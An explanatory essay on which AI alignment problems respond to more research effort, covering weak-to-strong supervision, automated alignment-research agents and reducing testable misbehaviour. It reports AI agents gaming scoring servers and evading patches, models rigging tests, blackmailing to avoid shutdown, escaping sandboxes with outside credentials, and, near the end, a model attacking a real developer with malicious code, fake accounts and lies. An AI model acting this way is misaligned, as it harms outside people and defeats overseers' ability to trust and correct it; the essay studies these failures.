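# Which open alignment problems yield to more effort, and which may not

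## What it means for a research problem to yield to effort

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then goes through further training that rewards highly rated answers. This training doesn't teach the model anything the ratings fail to capture. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper, traces concern about alignment back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the purpose people put into a machine had better be the one they really want.

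The failures of current AI systems are often mundane. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The more serious worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to notice or reverse its failures.

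People use the word "alignment" in different senses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but that research in practice deals only with behaviour because scientists know so little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any. Under a looser definition, an AI is aligned whenever it carries out the task a user sets. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that aligning a system in this sense just means making it better at its tasks. All spending on more capable models would then count as alignment progress, and the question of whether alignment yields to effort would be trivial. The interesting cases are systems that can do what people intend but do something else.

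A research problem *yields to effort* if adding computing power, data or researcher-hours produces measurable progress on the problem itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and reports his view that political will for international coordination, plus heavy investment in safety work, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. These claims concern total risk, and some problems might account for nearly all of the elasticity while others account for none. Anyone deciding where to put money or a career needs to know which problems those are.

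### What goes in and what comes out

Computing power ("compute") is the easiest of the three inputs to buy. Data means the examples a model learns from, along with expert judgements of what good work looks like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists scarce data among the obstacles to automating the field, because alignment is young and has few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Compute has started to substitute for the third input, researcher-hours. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic mentions an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their headcount than their AI assistants and coding tools. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that turns compute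 directly into alignment progress.

The output is harder to pin down. Researchers can rarely measure alignment itself, so they measure a proxy: something measurable that stands in for what they care about. Two proxies matter a good deal in what follows, and both are simple fractions. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, belongs to *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a more capable model with labels or feedback from a less capable one:

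PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

In practice, the best possible score is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the same model trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%. Then PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The other fraction, safety gap closed, comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. It measures how far a method moves a model from its starting score on safety tests towards a perfect score. If a model starts at 40% and ends at 70%, the method has closed half the gap.

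Either number can rise without progress on the problem. Anthropic concedes that evaluations like its own are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats this as a problem shared by capability benchmarks and safety research. In both, scores improve under optimisation while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms. In the regressional case, picking the top scorer also selects for luck. In the extremal case, a proxy that tracked its target over the ordinary range can stop tracking it at the extremes. In the causal case, someone can raise the score in a way that doesn't affect the target. In the adversarial case, a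 system under test can work against the measure. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a suspicious score alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

A higher score on a safety benchmark can also be poor evidence that alignment effort achieved anything. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company can present an ordinary capability gain as a safety advance ("safetywashing"). Scores on those benchmarks would have gone up anyway with the next, larger model.

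A benchmark can also hide progress if it is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close together that the test barely separates them. One analysis discussed by Ulurmak and Kurban found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A flat line on a saturated benchmark may mean only that the test can no longer measure improvement. Small gains deserve suspicion as well, because a review of 445 benchmark articles found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

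### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How far a proxy can go wrong depends on how well people can judge the work directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale whose two ends come from Leike.

A *crisp* task has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an alignment experiment are both crisp tasks.

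A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they used. Working out what an alignment paper's results imply is also a fuzzy task, but the answers are harder to judge.

A fuzzy task becomes *hard to supervise* when human judgement of it is systematically wrong, so that asking more people does not help. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, that light waves must travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A comparable task in alignment is judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about whether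 a future model is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided.

How hard a task is to supervise depends partly on who is judging, since work that is easy for a specialist to supervise can be hard for everyone else. Researchers use this difference to study hard supervision on tasks where the right answer is known.

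### How people check research

Carlsmith sorts whole areas of research, where Bowkis and colleagues sort single tasks, and he sorts them by the kind of check available.

In what he calls "number-go-up" research, researchers check whether a metric improved. His main example is a language model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able, has many such metrics. Alignment research has some too. For example, a team can try to reduce how often a model flatters its users (sycophancy) or games its tests (reward hacking).

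*Normal science* involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and what else it predicts. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of answering these, and credits the formal methods of mathematics and experiments that provide evidence against bad ideas. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group, including the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. Anyone who doubts such a result can change the conditions and run the experiment again. Alignment researchers have an advantage here over, say, neuroscientists, because they can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and their experiments run at the speed of computers.

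That leaves *conceptual research*, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. Philosophy and forecasting the far future are the standard cases. Carlsmith's alignment examples include early attempts to formalise what an agent is, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment at all. The label refers to how people check the work, not how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test. He rates humanity's record on conceptual research as fairly weak, though he grants that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree on the answers.

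The two schemes don't divide problems in the same way. An experiment can belong to normal science while the question of what it implies is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even a task that looks crisp, such as having an AI probe another model for faults, involves choices about which behaviours to look for and how to build the test.

Problems also move between Carlsmith's groups. Ideas about deceptive models and scalable oversight could at first only be argued about, and became testable as AI advanced. A problem may therefore still yield after years of conceptual work without visible progress, though this will be partly because models improved rather than because of the earlier effort.

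### Answers that nobody can safely look up

Some alignment questions have a plain empirical answer that would be too dangerous to observe. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note to colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but they may die if it fails. A petri-dish experiment endangers nobody, but its results may not match what happens in a human body. Medicine also has animal studies and small early trials, which fall between these extremes. Griffin worries that alignment may lack any such intermediate test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

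Feedback is easier to get in capabilities research than in alignment research. A developer who wants an economically productive AI can train it to grow a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, and then the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and even an irresponsible company could get some feedback at the last step. Vague research questions also get answered eventually, because good ideas improve benchmark scores. Griffin does not claim that any of this is safe, since the company may end up with a misaligned system, but he argues that the harm would not come from the measurement itself.

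An end-to-end test of alignment would mean deploying a misaligned superintelligence, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the training. The safe substitutes may be unreliable. For example, an AI rewarded for research that looks good to human evaluators would learn to produce research that looks good, whether or not it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that researchers have to rely on honesty tests, deliberately flawed models and probes of a model's internals, and that serious errors could go undetected when they judge how far the results carry over.

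The strength of this argument depends on how large the steps are between one generation of models and the next, which Griffin himself names as a crux. If AI improves smoothly, a test on today's model is something like an early trial for tomorrow's. Leike expects roughly this kind of continuous transition, with developers adapting their safeguards as they go. If abilities jump, the test on today's model is more like an experiment in a petri dish. The argument also doesn't apply to a fair number of alignment problems, such as chatbots that flatter people or claim to have finished jobs they abandoned, because these faults show up in ordinary use and do little harm there.

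### Four ways to absorb effort without yielding

The most obvious reason a problem fails to yield to effort is that nobody can score the answers. Wen and colleagues call a problem *outcome-gradable* when any proposed solution can be scored automatically, and they note that most of today's alignment research is not like that. Without a score, extra compute produces more candidate solutions but no way to choose among them. The same is true when the test that would produce the score is too unsafe to run.

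A problem may have a good measure of progress and still resist more effort because the work cannot be divided. *Parallel* work can go to many people or machines at once, while *serial* work has to proceed step by step. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents running side by side could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but only to the extent that they don't have to wait for one another. If a tenth of a project is strictly serial, no number of helpers can finish it more than ten times faster. Carlsmith therefore treats time as a separate resource, which a field can run out of while it still has plenty of money.

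Some problems get harder as models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. More capable models also produce more complicated work for people to check and have more ways to misbehave. Leike describes alignment today as running "on easy mode", since researchers can still read and understand what their models produce. Effort on a problem like this may help without improving the measured result, because each new model offsets the gain.

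Last, a theorem may rule out a general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. More effort cannot change that, though many useful tools settle the question for particular programs. In alignment, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes the position that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, but it explicitly does not claim that every alignment problem is unsolvable. Even if no general method exists, showing that a particular system cannot be made safe requires a separate argument.

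It is useful to distinguish these obstacles because they call for different responses. If there is no score for measuring progress, it might be worth paying people to invent one. Work that has to be done in sequence needs to start early, and a problem that keeps changing needs steady funding just to keep up with it. If a theorem rules out a solution, that is a reason to change the question.

### The seven cases

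Seven open problems serve as the evidence:

- training a strong model under a weak supervisor
- reducing bad behaviour that tests can detect
- making models resist hostile inputs
- explaining what happens inside a model
- judging work that people cannot check
- building theory meant to hold for AI of any ability
- finding general guarantees and agreed values

Each problem qualified because there is a record of both the effort people put in and the results they got. For some problems, the recorded effort is the money and machine-hours spent on a single experiment, and for others it is a decade of work by a handful of theorists.

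Requiring a record probably biases the selection towards measurable problems, because problems with a good metric leave fuller records. It also excludes problems that nobody has seriously tried to solve, and a lack of progress on a neglected problem is very weak evidence about whether effort would work.

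## Training a strong model under a weak supervisor

Training a model on people's ratings works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the answer is a million lines of intricate code, they probably can't, and the model may then learn to repeat their mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem on tasks where people still know the right answers. The OpenAI team put a small model in the human's place and had it supervise a much larger one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the errors. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see the best it could do.

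The large model might learn to copy its teacher, including the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model already learns a great deal from pretraining on text. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The teacher then only has to draw out that knowledge, and flawed labels might be enough.

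Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the weak teacher's score and the strong model's best possible score that the student closes. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model's best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has gained 4.6 of the 20 available points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

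Measuring the ceiling requires correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise a model on work they cannot judge. Researchers can therefore compute PGR only on stand-in problems. They will have to apply the methods they find there to the real problem without this measure of how well they work.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experimental scores may be too optimistic for future models. First, future models that have learned from huge amounts of human writing may find human errors easy to imitate, whereas the large models in the experiment had no special practice at imitating small ones. Second, the large models had probably seen human-level answers to similar tasks during training, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

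### What simple methods recovered in 2023

The first results suggested that the problem yields to effort. On 22 standard language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training on the teacher's labels recovered about a quarter of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagrees. This raised the median recovery to nearly 80%.

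Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. This is the task closest to real alignment work, because developers use reward models to train their assistants. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and extra training on the text of the replies, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's errors. None of the methods worked in every setting.

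### The April 2026 experiment

Wen and colleagues worked on a version of the hard case. Their teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two openly available models with roughly half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose this pair partly because each training run took less than two hours.

They built three datasets of two-way choices: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each has an ordinary test set and a second one with less familiar questions. For coding, the second set contains harder problems than any in training.

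Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. The team then gave the same problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), the researchers' code for the four methods, and access to a forum for sharing findings with the other agents. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Within five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

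The human baseline is fairly easy to beat. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents' best score is also the highest of many submissions to the same test set, so luck inflates it a little.

The comparison looks fair on cost, though. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in a follow-up covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before any computing, close to what the agents cost.

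### How one of the agents' methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best of the five scored 0.93 on the chat data, and it goes like this:

1. The program shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and records the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It searches these for a pattern that gives consistent verdicts, so that swapping the replies also swaps the verdict. This step needs no labels, but it can't establish which end of the pattern means "better". The program settles that by choosing the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
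2. The program compares these verdicts with the teacher's labels. Where the two agree, the example gets a weight that depends on how confident they are. Where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the example gets very little weight.
3. The strong model trains for one pass on the teacher's labels, with the heavily weighted examples turning up more often.
4. The program then makes small random changes to some of the model's parameters. It tries each change and its exact opposite on 200 unlabelled examples, and shifts the model towards whichever gives more confident and more symmetric answers. For example, a model that gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first should give reply B a 10% chance when B comes first.
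5. The program does all of this from 16 random starting points, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest.

The method uses the teacher's labels in the first three steps, but the search in step 4 uses no labels. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar idea in 2023, when they listed consistency among the properties that researchers might be able to measure without correct answers.

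Some much simpler methods also did well. One trained the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then for three gentler passes on all of them. It scored 0.68, about three times the human result. Training on confident labels was one of the four methods the researchers had already tuned by hand, so much of the agents' advantage may have come from trying more variations on familiar ideas.

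The complexity of the agents' methods rose early on and then levelled off while PGR kept climbing. This is mildly reassuring, because a method made of twenty tricks would probably fit only the data it was built on. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

### Why the agents needed different starting points

The 0.97 came from a team in which people had given each agent its own short, vague research direction. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes one in *Import AI 454*, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without any labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives another example, which was to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals.

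A second team of nine agents started without directions. They soon converged on a few kinds of ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the first team and finished lower, at almost triple the human baseline.

Wen and colleagues tracked the crowding by sorting every idea into one of eleven families and computing the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety, of the mix. With nine agents, entropy is 0 bits if all of them work in the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Entropy fell sharply in the undirected team but not in the directed one. Such convergence limits how much progress more machines can bring, because agents that settle on the same idea largely duplicate one another's work.

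The evidence for this is thin because the comparison includes only one team of each kind. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between variety and performance in their experiments, where variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. Their agents worked on different problems and all started from the same literature survey, so variety may matter more in some settings than in others.

More detailed guidance seems to make the agents perform worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence (propose, plan, code, test, train) did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. The agents without one tended to try a small experiment before committing to a full one. Agents also did worse when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

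People did more in this research than propose directions, which Clark describes as "the only meaningful role a human played". They also chose a problem with a clear score, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given answers away, and threw out the entries that involved cheating.

### Whether the methods carry over

To test whether the agents' methods would generalize, the researchers took two of the best from the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The stronger method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

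The researchers tested one of the agents' methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. If they are right, the highest-scoring methods have not yet been tested with the production system.

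The method prompts the strong model, in several wordings, to pick the better of two replies, and records how strongly the model leans each way. It also estimates how error-prone the teacher is on different kinds of example. It then combines the two using Bayes' rule, giving the strong model's leaning more weight where the teacher looks unreliable. The program trains the student on the corrected labels, updates the labels, and trains again. On the production data, the base model's leanings were too weak to correct the labels much, which helps explain the failure.

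Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, by making the model answer with only an A or B instead of letting it reason first. That could well be the reason, but they haven't tested it. They also offer a less encouraging explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. One trial of one method can't settle which explanation is right.

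### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and skipped the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs against tests they had written. They also grouped solutions by which AI model had probably produced them, because some groups were right more often than others.

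Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever scored best, which is an example of regressional Goodhart's law. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing a prediction and seeing how the score changed.

Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The team had run the main experiment on the chat data because it was the hardest of the three to game. Still, the researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept cheating.

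Researchers often test a method on unfamiliar questions to detect shortcuts, but this check also failed on mathematics and coding, because the shortcuts worked on the unfamiliar questions too. Testing the method on a dataset that played no part in developing it is a stronger check. The 0.94 and 0.47 came from such tests, so they are better evidence of real progress than the 0.97.

Monitoring the agents' work is another option, though current monitors miss a lot. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 169 records of research agents cheating on 13 tasks, one of which reused the April environment. AI monitors then had to pick out the cheating commands. The median record contained 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands was one. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

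About three-quarters of those records contained cheating that the researchers had inserted, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Explicitly forbidding cheating is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace checking for it. Li and colleagues did not measure PGR, so their work does not replicate the April result, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

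### Who designs the evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding models, data and metrics that agents can optimise against without overfitting. Their experiment supports this, because ideas were plentiful and easy to produce, while a trustworthy score took a lot of human work. Chen and colleagues report that optimising against only one safety benchmark did not produce methods that generalised. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, in the early stages of automation, people will judge whether a model is gaming a metric.

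Agents might eventually build the evaluations too, but so far they need a lot of help. Li and colleagues had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for research agents. Working alone, it produced a benchmark on which Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scored 98, so the benchmark could barely separate good systems from better ones. When people wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material for a benchmark about peer review, the same two models scored 43.5 and 65.9. A one-sentence instruction helped far less. The unaided result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues expect agents to get better at this.

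The contrast is sharper when there is no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage each. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the April team had used. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and clearly rejected both. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. But each agent spent less than half of its budget, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure.

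Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision could help with research that has no automatic score. If agents found methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train other agents to evaluate such research. The methods would then have to work on hard-to-supervise tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress despite considerable effort.

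## Reducing bad behaviour that can be tested for

Researchers can catch many alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, with tests that don't depend on hard-to-supervise judgement. All three have public benchmarks, so a program can score any proposed fix. Extra effort should therefore be at least as likely to help with these failures as with any other alignment problem.

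### How the August 2026 study worked

Chen and colleagues put AI agents to work on ten failures, one at a time. Besides those three, the list covered hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty and two kinds of hostile input. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, the research loop went like this:

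1. Four agents read the research literature and write a shared survey.
2. Five other agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web and picks a method.
3. The agent writes up the method as a short paper before it trains anything, so it can't invent a rationale once it has seen the result.
4. A monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
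5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result.
6. The agent posts its score and code to a forum that all five can read, then starts again with its notes on what it has tried.

This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks. The agents are told which benchmarks count but never see the questions. Their score is the geometric mean of the safety gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when a method's improvements are uneven. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The scoring program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

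By this measure, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary.

### Whether the fixes carried over

Those percentages come from benchmarks that the agents were trying to beat, so the researchers added three further tests. The first used a benchmark that the agents were never told about, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The researchers also applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.

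The third test was *automated auditing*, which developers also use on their commercial models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes an auditing agent that is given a scenario, such as an AI that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent plays out the scenario with the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a separate judge model grades the transcript. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. This is the cleanest of the three tests, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

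Beating an untrained model is easier than closing 96% of a gap, though, and the benchmark and audit results sometimes differed. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but in the audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Cheating doesn't seem to explain the results. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

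### The comparison with human researchers

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human proposals closed 20%, but these figures overstate the agents' advantage. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours to write down an idea, with no chance to test and revise it. Luck also inflates the agents' figure, which is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

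The 20% is also an average over six people. Anthropic says that Claude's best deception method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that one researcher, working blind for a day, closed around two-thirds of the gap.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either, but as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to outperform the best human idea, and model usage cost about $4 an hour.

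The ideas may hardly have mattered. The researchers started 30 runs from a human-written idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well, unlike the two teams in April. For each failure, the agents mostly converged on whatever method was already favoured in the literature. As in April, much of their advantage may have come from trying many small variations on known methods, which agents can now do given enough compute.

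### How the agents reduced sycophancy

The study defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. About 98% of the agents' methods for reducing it used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

To do this, one first needs non-sycophantic answers from a sycophantic model. The standard approach is to ask for them in the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude instead used *activation steering*, which adjusts the model's internal numbers while it writes. The program pushes those numbers away from the patterns that go with flattery, then trains the model on the less flattering answers that result. After training, the model should give such answers without the push.

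No stronger model supplies the right answers here. Across all ten failures, 74% of the methods used the small model's own output. This suggests that these models could already behave well and training only had to make them do so more often, which may be why such short training runs worked.

Sycophancy was still fairly hard to reduce. Chen and colleagues ran extra trials to see which parts of their set-up mattered. With the full set-up, the agents closed only 23% of the gap in one trial and 29% in another. Removing the shared forum cut the first figure to 17%, and removing the literature survey cut the second to 21%. Each condition was a single run, so these differences could be noise.

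### A weaker Claude model trains a stronger one

In the most ambitious trial, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a commercial model to work on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, and it could only write training data, not invent new training methods. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, increased evaluation awareness or made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

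Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Tülu 3, an openly published training pipeline, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure is generous, because Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only these ten failures. This is also a weak test of supervising a more capable model, since the two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

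A bigger open question is whether the gains survive later training, which the study didn't test. Developers go on to train their models heavily on coding and other long tasks, and rewarding success on those tasks can encourage cheating.

### The production record in 2025 and 2026

Leike's account of 2025 gives some reason to think that testable bad behaviour can be reduced. Early that year, newly trained models worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. By Anthropic's automated audits, alignment then improved quickly. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 was better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period.

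Anthropic used simple fixes to stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. It made some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike says the measured rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He also calls automated auditing a very imperfect metric, though the best available.

Progress in 2026 has been less steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 and less than in Mythos 5. A larger improvement came in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), in the trade publication Help Net Security. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or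 credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Judged by test scores, this problem yields to effort about as well as any in alignment. Developers find a fault, create training data to correct it, and see it shrink. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

### The July 2026 attack

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

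XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, after failing by permitted means, targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outsider spotted the malicious part, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put it back. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm. This was the worst case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

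Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also broke into real systems during tests built by another evaluator. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which makes their behaviour easier to excuse. Even so, the summer's incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

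These events don't contradict the blackmail result, since a score of zero on one failure is weak evidence about another. They reveal a weakness in tests that question a model, which AISI's follow-up experiments identified. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that Mythos 5 had been working from and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on, this time in a simulation, or asked it directly about the situation.

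After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, so it would have scored well on a benchmark made of questions. But even after 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. With a further section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

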